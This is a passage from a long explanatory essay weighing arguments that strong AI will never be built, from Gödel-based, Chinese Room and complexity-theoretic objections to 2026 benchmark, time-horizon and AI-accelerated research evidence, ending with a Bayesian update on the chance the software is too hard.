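| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 200,000 times | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 2 million times | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within days | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million times | 30% |
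| A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10^37 | 20 billion times | 20% |
| Engineers must match all of evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion times | 10% |
| More than any of these | — | — | 10% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether strong AI is never built, though a system that needed more than 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms might need much less with better ones. Cotra forecast about a 78% chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2100.

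Removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes Ajeya Cotra's forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the improvement at about 200%. Combined with growth in computing, this meant that effective computing for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The faster growth favors methods that need less computing, but it is weak evidence about repeating evolution, because the improvements came from training neural networks in other ways.

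A claim that strong AI will never be built also covers far more time than a forecast for 2100. With perfect chips, a civilisation could spread 10^41 operations over a thousand years and use 5% to 50% as much energy each year as humanity does now. But to simulate the most detailed neuron models, the same chips would need all of Earth's sunlight for at least 200 million years.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that every cleverer method fails permanently. If engineers could certainly fall back on repeating evolution, the chance that the software is never written would drop to zero. If the fallback had a 20% chance of working after the other methods failed, it would drop to 8%. If repeating evolution always took more computing than anyone could get, it would stay at 10%. She should probably give the fallback a low chance, because the cleverer methods might all fail because intelligence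 takes extraordinary luck to find, and then repeating evolution would probably fail too.

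## Could the software be impossible or out of reach in practice?

The software for strong AI could be out of reach in three ways. Perhaps no program can be generally intelligent, just as a disease might have no cure. Perhaps such a program is possible, but finding it would take more computing than anyone will ever have, just as a cure might be hidden among more molecules than chemists could ever test. Or perhaps there will be enough computing, but people will never come up with the necessary ideas, just as they might never understand a disease well enough to find its cure.

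These claims need different kinds of evidence. Mathematicians could in principle prove that no program does some precisely defined task, or that no fast method finds such a program. A claim about what human science will never discover is a forecast about people, which nobody can prove.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of rules for arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. For any such system F, he could construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, G would be false, so F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

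The philosopher John Lucas used this against AI in 1961, and Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. Suppose a program, F, could prove everything human mathematicians can. They could examine F, write out its sentence G and recognise that G is true. But F cannot prove G, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to every program, so no program can match human mathematicians. The argument still has followers, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the challenges to the theory that minds are computers.

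The problem is the step where the mathematicians recognise that G is true. They can prove that G is true if F is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, they would have to know that F is consistent. A program that captured all of human mathematics would be enormously complicated, and they might have no way to check that it was consistent. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched them exactly might well be inconsistent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that Lucas also tacitly assumes that a real program on a real machine is a perfect logician that can instantly prove everything its rules allow, when it may be more like a person.

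Even a sound version would establish little about strong AI. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, Lucas's argument puts no limit on what intelligent machines can do in practice. A machine that failed to recognise its own Gödel sentence could still run a company or design a bridge, and strong AI has to match people at nearly all tasks, not every one. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose thinks the mind may carry out a form of computation that no ordinary computer can perform. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never match mathematicians, but machines that use the same physical processes as the brain might later do so, a possibility Chalmers also allowed for.

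*A third transition in science?* reaches a similar conclusion from different premises, that living things keep finding new uses for what is around them and that no mathematics based on set theory can capture these uses. It infers that organisms are not universal computers and that general AI is impossible. If the argument were sound, it would support the view that no computer could ever have general AI, but its proponents doubt that anyone can prove it formally. The inference also looks weak. People can't list every use of a screwdriver in advance either, and they get by because they can think of a new one when they need it.

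### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a huge rule book. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and pushes back other characters that are excellent answers. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Like the man, a computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

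The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the man, the rule book and the room understand it together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that the man's head would contain two minds, one of which understood Chinese.

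The dispute hardly matters for forecasting, because Searle's story assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and strong AI need not understand anything. Even if Searle is right, his argument gives no reason to expect that strong AI will arrive late or never. Armstrong and colleagues extracted some testable predictions from the intuitions behind the argument, but these were mostly criticisms of the AI research of Searle's day.

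### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, aim directly at what machines can do. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail. In outline it goes:

1. Engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the brain's intelligence in software.
2. To emulate it, they need a mathematical model that predicts how it behaves.
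3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system.
4. So strong AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on its long history and not just on the last step or two. Averages over its past also leave out information that matters for its future. A conversation is an example. What your sister says next may depend on a remark you made ten years ago, and she may say something that nobody has ever said. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no collection of past conversations, however large, is an adequate sample from which a machine could learn to hold new ones.

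Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, finds a gap in step 3. Landgrebe and Smith review the "known" types of mathematical model and show that none of them fits. To conclude that strong AI is impossible, they would also have to rule out every type that mathematicians might still invent. Rapaport also doubts that they have considered all the existing types. They name three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he adds three more, one of which researchers at his and Smith's university had used in AI for some 40 years.

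He also doubts that engineers need such precise models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide, but human drivers don't meet that standard. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. The same goes for step 1, since a machine could match what people achieve without copying how their brains do it.

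Predicting what a system will do is also much harder than producing behaviour of the same kind. No meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but a climate model can generate a realistic year of Parisian weather. A program that can't predict your sister's next remark may still be able to make a sensible one of its own.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would show that strong AI can never be built only if no possible mathematics could capture intelligence in software. Rapaport makes a good case that they have shown at most that today's mathematics cannot do it, which would imply a delay.

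### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Some problems have solutions that would take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. If the number of steps is n², a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it is 2ⁿ, a problem of that size takes about 10^30 steps, and a chip that does 10^15 steps a second would need 40 million years.

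van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a suitable program exists. Their claim is that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a supply of examples, each of which pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, A, of limited length that behaves at least slightly like a person. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, her program must satisfy

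Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², her program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Her method also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

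To show that this is still too hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given examples, each pairing a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions.

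If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could give it the puzzle's examples instead of human behaviour and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, the data would contain a pattern, and if it failed after many attempts, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara has shown to be impossible, so no such learning method can exist.

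Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human behaviour takes astronomical resources in all but trivially simple situations. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that seem human until somebody tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because assembling the parts would be intractable.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof addresses a different problem from the one van Rooij and colleagues describe. They describe Dr Ingenia's task as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to learn from almost any examples that a computer could generate quickly.

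A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. If it failed on them, nobody could tell whether they contained no pattern or a pattern unlike human behaviour. The method would therefore not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear. According to Guerzhoy, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

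He tests the proof by substituting other tasks. If the examples were labeled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, the mathematics would be the same. The theorem would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The theorem would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

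Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers mostly follow grammar, and the scenes that people react to have edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy contrasts this with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Examples from a hash function are easy to generate but practically impossible to learn from. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is as hard as learning a hash function. They would also have to account for methods with useful built-in assumptions, such as networks designed around the structure of images.

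People can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so one could argue that human behaviour must include some patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy accepts that no machine could learn to predict a message that somebody had encrypted with a secret random key, but a human observer couldn't predict it either. The task might become much easier if the examples included the person's written working.

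*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so a method can be good at some tasks only if it is bad at others. This rules out a machine that learns everything equally well, but people don't learn that way either, and strong AI only has to match people. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say that an earlier argument of this kind does not rule out a program that outdoes everyone in every situation a person will ever meet.

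Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he accepts that engineers may never find the right built-in assumptions. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Its central point is that van Rooij and colleagues' proof applies to a broader problem than the one they set out to study, and this seems correct.

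The practical predictions they draw from the theorem also look doubtful. They infer that existing AI systems fail even Dr Ingenia's very low standard. But a random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and chatbots give sensible replies all the time.

### Would the theorem rule out children too?

Children also learn from the behaviour of the people around them, and it takes them about twenty years. If human thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain is a physical computer running a learning method. A theorem that ruled out every fast method of learning human behaviour would therefore rule out the way children learn it.

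Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has given them brains that are ready to pick up language and social life. But Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same head start. They could also point out that the theorem describes how the work grows as situations get longer, and that a child meets only situations of limited length. But engineers who want to match people also only have to handle situations of limited length.

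The difficulty might instead lie in finding a brain that is ready to learn. Evolution produced one, so Guerzhoy argues that if the mind is physical and the task is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that belief than accept so much luck. He is too quick to dismiss luck, since the selection effect could hide it from us. But luck can explain only how the first such brain appeared, not how billions of children have since learned to talk.

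People seem to cope with many problems that are intractable in general. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew attention to the frame problem of working out which of your beliefs need to change when something happens. If you move a cup, the coffee moves with it but the table stays where it is. Solving this exactly in every case is intractable, but nobody claims people do that. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes a similar problem, choosing a rational action, which is also intractable in some cases. People still act sensibly most of the time, presumably because they face easier cases or settle for imperfect answers.

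Machines can do the same. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances now deliver most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. Encryption stays hard to break because its designers chose problems with no exploitable structure, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be hard for machines to learn.

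If somebody repaired the theorem to cover human behaviour, it would strongly support "never" along one route, because faster chips make little difference to a task whose difficulty grows exponentially. But van Rooij and colleagues write mainly about the "next few decades", and the engineer in their problem, Dr Ingenia, has only examples of behaviour to work from. Researchers who copied a brain's wiring would have information that Dr Ingenia lacks.

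### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

The remaining possibility is that people won't work out how to write the software. Early AI researchers did not expect this to be a problem. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" they would handle the full range of problems that humans can.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers of the time mostly assumed that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, and that a programmer could write those rules down. Dreyfus replied that much human skill doesn't work that way. A good driver doesn't calculate when to brake, and a cook who smells burning knows that the smell matters more than the colour of the pan. People acquire this sense of what matters by living in the world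 with a body and with needs. Spelling it out in rules would require further rules for when to apply them, and so on without end. He therefore expected progress to stall after early successes on narrow problems, and he compared extrapolating from those successes to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

Armstrong and colleagues later compared Dreyfus's predictions with those of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 summer workshop that launched the field. Its organisers were leading experts who hoped for significant advances within a couple of months. Their forecast proved wildly inaccurate, though by any reasonable standard it should have been more reliable than that of Dreyfus, an outsider, who was "very prescient". Armstrong and colleagues think he could have improved AI research if he had been less hostile to the researchers. He was less impressive on chess, having mocked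 the programs of the early 1960s before one called Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

His success is a good reason to distrust confident dates for strong AI, but only a weak reason to think it will never be built. He foresaw the failure of hand-written rules. A system that learns from examples can pick up habits that nobody has put into words, so his main argument implies only a delay until engineers change their methods. He also thought that, to share our sense of what matters, a machine might need a human-like body and human needs. If so, software alone would never be enough, though engineers could still try to build a suitable robot.

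### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a more general reason for delay in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to transform humanity by 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because writing the software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. In their view, research on a complicated natural system gets harder as it advances, a problem they called the complexity brake. Each answer reveals further details, which require more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories.

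To illustrate such a brake with invented numbers, suppose that strong AI requires ten more discoveries, that the first would take five years at today's level of effort, and that each requires twice as much work as the one before. If the amount of research stays constant, the tenth discovery takes 2,560 years and all ten take about 5,100. If the research effort doubles every 20 years, all ten take about 150 years. In both cases, researchers eventually build strong AI. Allen and Greaves expected people at the end of this century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near, but they allowed that it might happen one day. A brake supports the claim that strong AI will never be built only if it eventually stops progress altogether, because people run out of ideas or give up.

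Kurzweil replied that they had overestimated how much there is to understand. The brain contains an enormous number of connections, but the human genome, which guides its construction, holds only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he also has a general theory that every individual technology eventually levels off, but a better one replaces it each time. Fisher and Severini think that disputes like this depend more on people's beliefs about the history of technology than on technical knowledge. That seems right here, since nobody can count the remaining discoveries.

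The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied a similar idea to machines that design better machines. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure seems too low, because the team had already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If the AI can handle twice as much difficulty as the team could, its successor should be about 40% more intelligent than the AI, and later generations would level off at four times the team's intelligence. In either case, the limit applies only after somebody has built strong AI, so it is no reason to think that nobody will.

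Results in complexity theory about how hard it is to understand minds do not necessarily put the software permanently out of reach. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a 2021 result by Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij. They showed that inferring the mental processes behind people's behaviour is intractable even with complete and perfect data, and that no computer can solve some versions of the problem. If this applied to the real human mind, psychologists might never work out from behaviour alone how it operates. But neuroscientists can also study the brain directly, and a result about inference in general may not hold for the human mind in particular, for the reasons Guerzhoy gives.

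In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers bases his pessimism on the physical limits of computation rather than the difficulty of the ideas. Hardware limits could make today's methods too expensive, but they can't show that general intelligence needs more energy or material than people can supply, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

The complexity brake also assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. Breeders produced faster horses and sweeter apples for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Similarly, engineers who train a large network on examples choose its design, data and goal but don't write the rules it ends up following. If that method can reach general intelligence, slow progress in understanding the mind need not delay it.

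## What do present AI systems show about how hard the software is?

Engineers can train a large network without a theory of the mind, so one way to judge whether the software for strong AI is too hard to build is to look at what trained systems can do. By December 2026, they could do enough to refute some versions of the claim that it is too hard. It is no longer plausible that machines can't do original mathematics or handle a kind of problem nobody prepared them for. The claim that training works well only where a computer can check the answer is much more plausible. Present systems can provide evidence against the claim that no method will ever work, but they can't refute it.

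### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of those 48 problems, which is a reason to suspect cheating. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, though the samples are too small for the difference to mean much.

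The test also had faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that two Tier 4 problems had affected earlier scores, one because the marking software was wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI's 98% is for that version. A faulty answer key usually lowers a model's score, so some of the rise from 38% to 98% may come from the corrections.

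Epoch AI had earlier tried to estimate how many FrontierMath problems existing models could ever solve. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and found that repeated attempts would probably never solve more than half. All runs of all models together solved 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that those models would stay below 70% even with unlimited attempts. This estimate was reasonable but did not apply to later models.

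Machines have also begun to solve problems that nobody had solved before. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is right, machines can probably do more than rearrange known mathematics, though it doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed.

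ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

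The 62.7% is from the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% is from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the like-for-like gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many news stories compared the 7.8% with the 99.9% instead.

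A harness can make software look less capable than it is. In July OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Sol's official score therefore partly reflected a limit of the harness, which makes it weaker evidence of a deep limit in the software.

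With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the games' levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks.

### Longer tasks and the limits of measurement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model that nearly always completes ten-minute tasks, completes two-hour tasks half the time and rarely completes day-long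 tasks has a horizon of two hours.

A horizon can grow without limit, but METR needs long enough tasks to measure it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and in early March Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for it.

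METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

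The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that this describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates from the companies' own data that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 times OpenAI's real figure. Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the messiness of real work would account for only about a factor of three. Naam also argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is harder to dismiss.

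OpenAI's own summary of the data is more optimistic. In *Research acceleration*, it estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, far short of METR's figure of a working week. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now give them harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

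### Where agents still need people

More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's data for January to July needed a person to intervene at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In the later data, agents' abilities were very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

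People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in post-training and safety credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pre-training specialists had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

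In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, time on specialised chips and internet access. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

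The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their judgment was much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their drafts weren't good enough, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

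Two papers are a tiny sample, and the human authors knew that a machine had written what they were marking. Companies have released stronger models since, though one project went wrong in much the same ways when the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human authors. This is the most hopeful detail for engineers, because if a model can recognise good research, they can use its judgments to train another model to produce it. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

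METR's November tests found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plausible reason is that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. This method needs huge numbers of attempts that a computer can mark quickly. A computer can test a program within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

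### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The complexity brake, the idea that research on the mind gets harder as it advances, would matter much less if machines did more of the research. Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from a private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

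METR's staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

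METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle how much AI contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

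Anthropic's employees guessed that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with a mere doubling in the pace of progress, unless something other than staff time limits the research. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

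So Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research is out of date, or nearly so. But the index measures success on benchmarks, and a company could improve twice as fast on those while making slow progress on judgment.

### The 2023 estimates, three years on

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that someone would find the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043, because progress was promising although nobody yet knew how to do it. The recent results in mathematics, games and programming are a good reason to raise that estimate. How far to raise it depends on whether the same algorithms can learn judgment, since transformative AGI must do nearly every valuable task.

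Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more doubtful that machines would learn faster than people, and gave this a 40% chance. People learn many skills over years by making one attempt after another and getting feedback on each, and a machine that learned the same way might take just as long. They thought that faster learning would require new ways to simulate the work or to practise many attempts at once. Reinforcement learning now does this for coding and mathematics. No one has yet found a good way to do it for skills such as choosing a research question, where the feedback is slow and hard to simulate.

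Their lowest probability for any software or hardware requirement was 16%, for running costs below $25 an hour. They guessed that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that AGI would probably need a similar amount, give or take a factor of 10,000. Matching the brain would take at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for each simulated worker, which would cost $200,000 an hour at $2 an hour per chip.

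Today's agents cost far less than that. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and each day agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. These may be different kinds of average, but together they suggest a cost of around $50 an hour. In an hour, an agent might do several hours' worth of a person's work or produce nothing useful. Machines can still cost much more than people. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, for which ARC Prize could have paid people to attempt nearly 1,500 games.

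Cost therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2023, at least for work that machines can already do. Nobody knows what it would cost to have them do the rest. The algorithms matter most to whether strong AI is ever built, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60% estimate for them was already the most optimistic of the three.

### Would a plateau be permanent?

Progress could slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing. If a company raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing from the same budget, but the company can do this only once. METR's November figures show no sign of the slowdown yet. Even with the slowdown, the post suggests a median of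 three years until AGI.

The best-known critics of current methods expect a longer delay. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because predicting text can't provide the understanding of the physical world that a child gets by watching and acting. He wants to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs from their training, and wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

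The ARC-AGI-3 results are awkward for Marcus's criticism, since nobody trained Astra on those games. But they also fit his proposed remedy well. Astra invented a compact notation for the objects and rules in each game. When ARC Prize let it run its own code, it wrote maze solvers and planning programs, so a neural network was building symbolic tools.

Many researchers have shared these critics' doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the 2026 results, and some might answer differently now.

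None of this is evidence that strong AI will never be built. LeCun and Marcus both expect other methods to succeed where language models fail, and the survey asked only about existing approaches. A plateau ends when somebody finds a better method, so the software would be a permanent barrier only if every method anyone ever tried failed. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1970s and again around 2000, before they became the dominant approach in the 2010s. Someone who concluded during either period that the approach was finished would have been wrong, even if progress had stalled.

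### How far to update

Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the software was too hard, meaning that nobody would ever write it. Suppose also that she considers the results of 2025 and 2026 ten times as likely if the software can be written as if it can't. Bayes' theorem says how to revise her estimate:

new odds = old odds × P(results if too hard) / P(results if feasible)

Her old odds were 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing by ten gives 0.043, which is a probability of about 4%.

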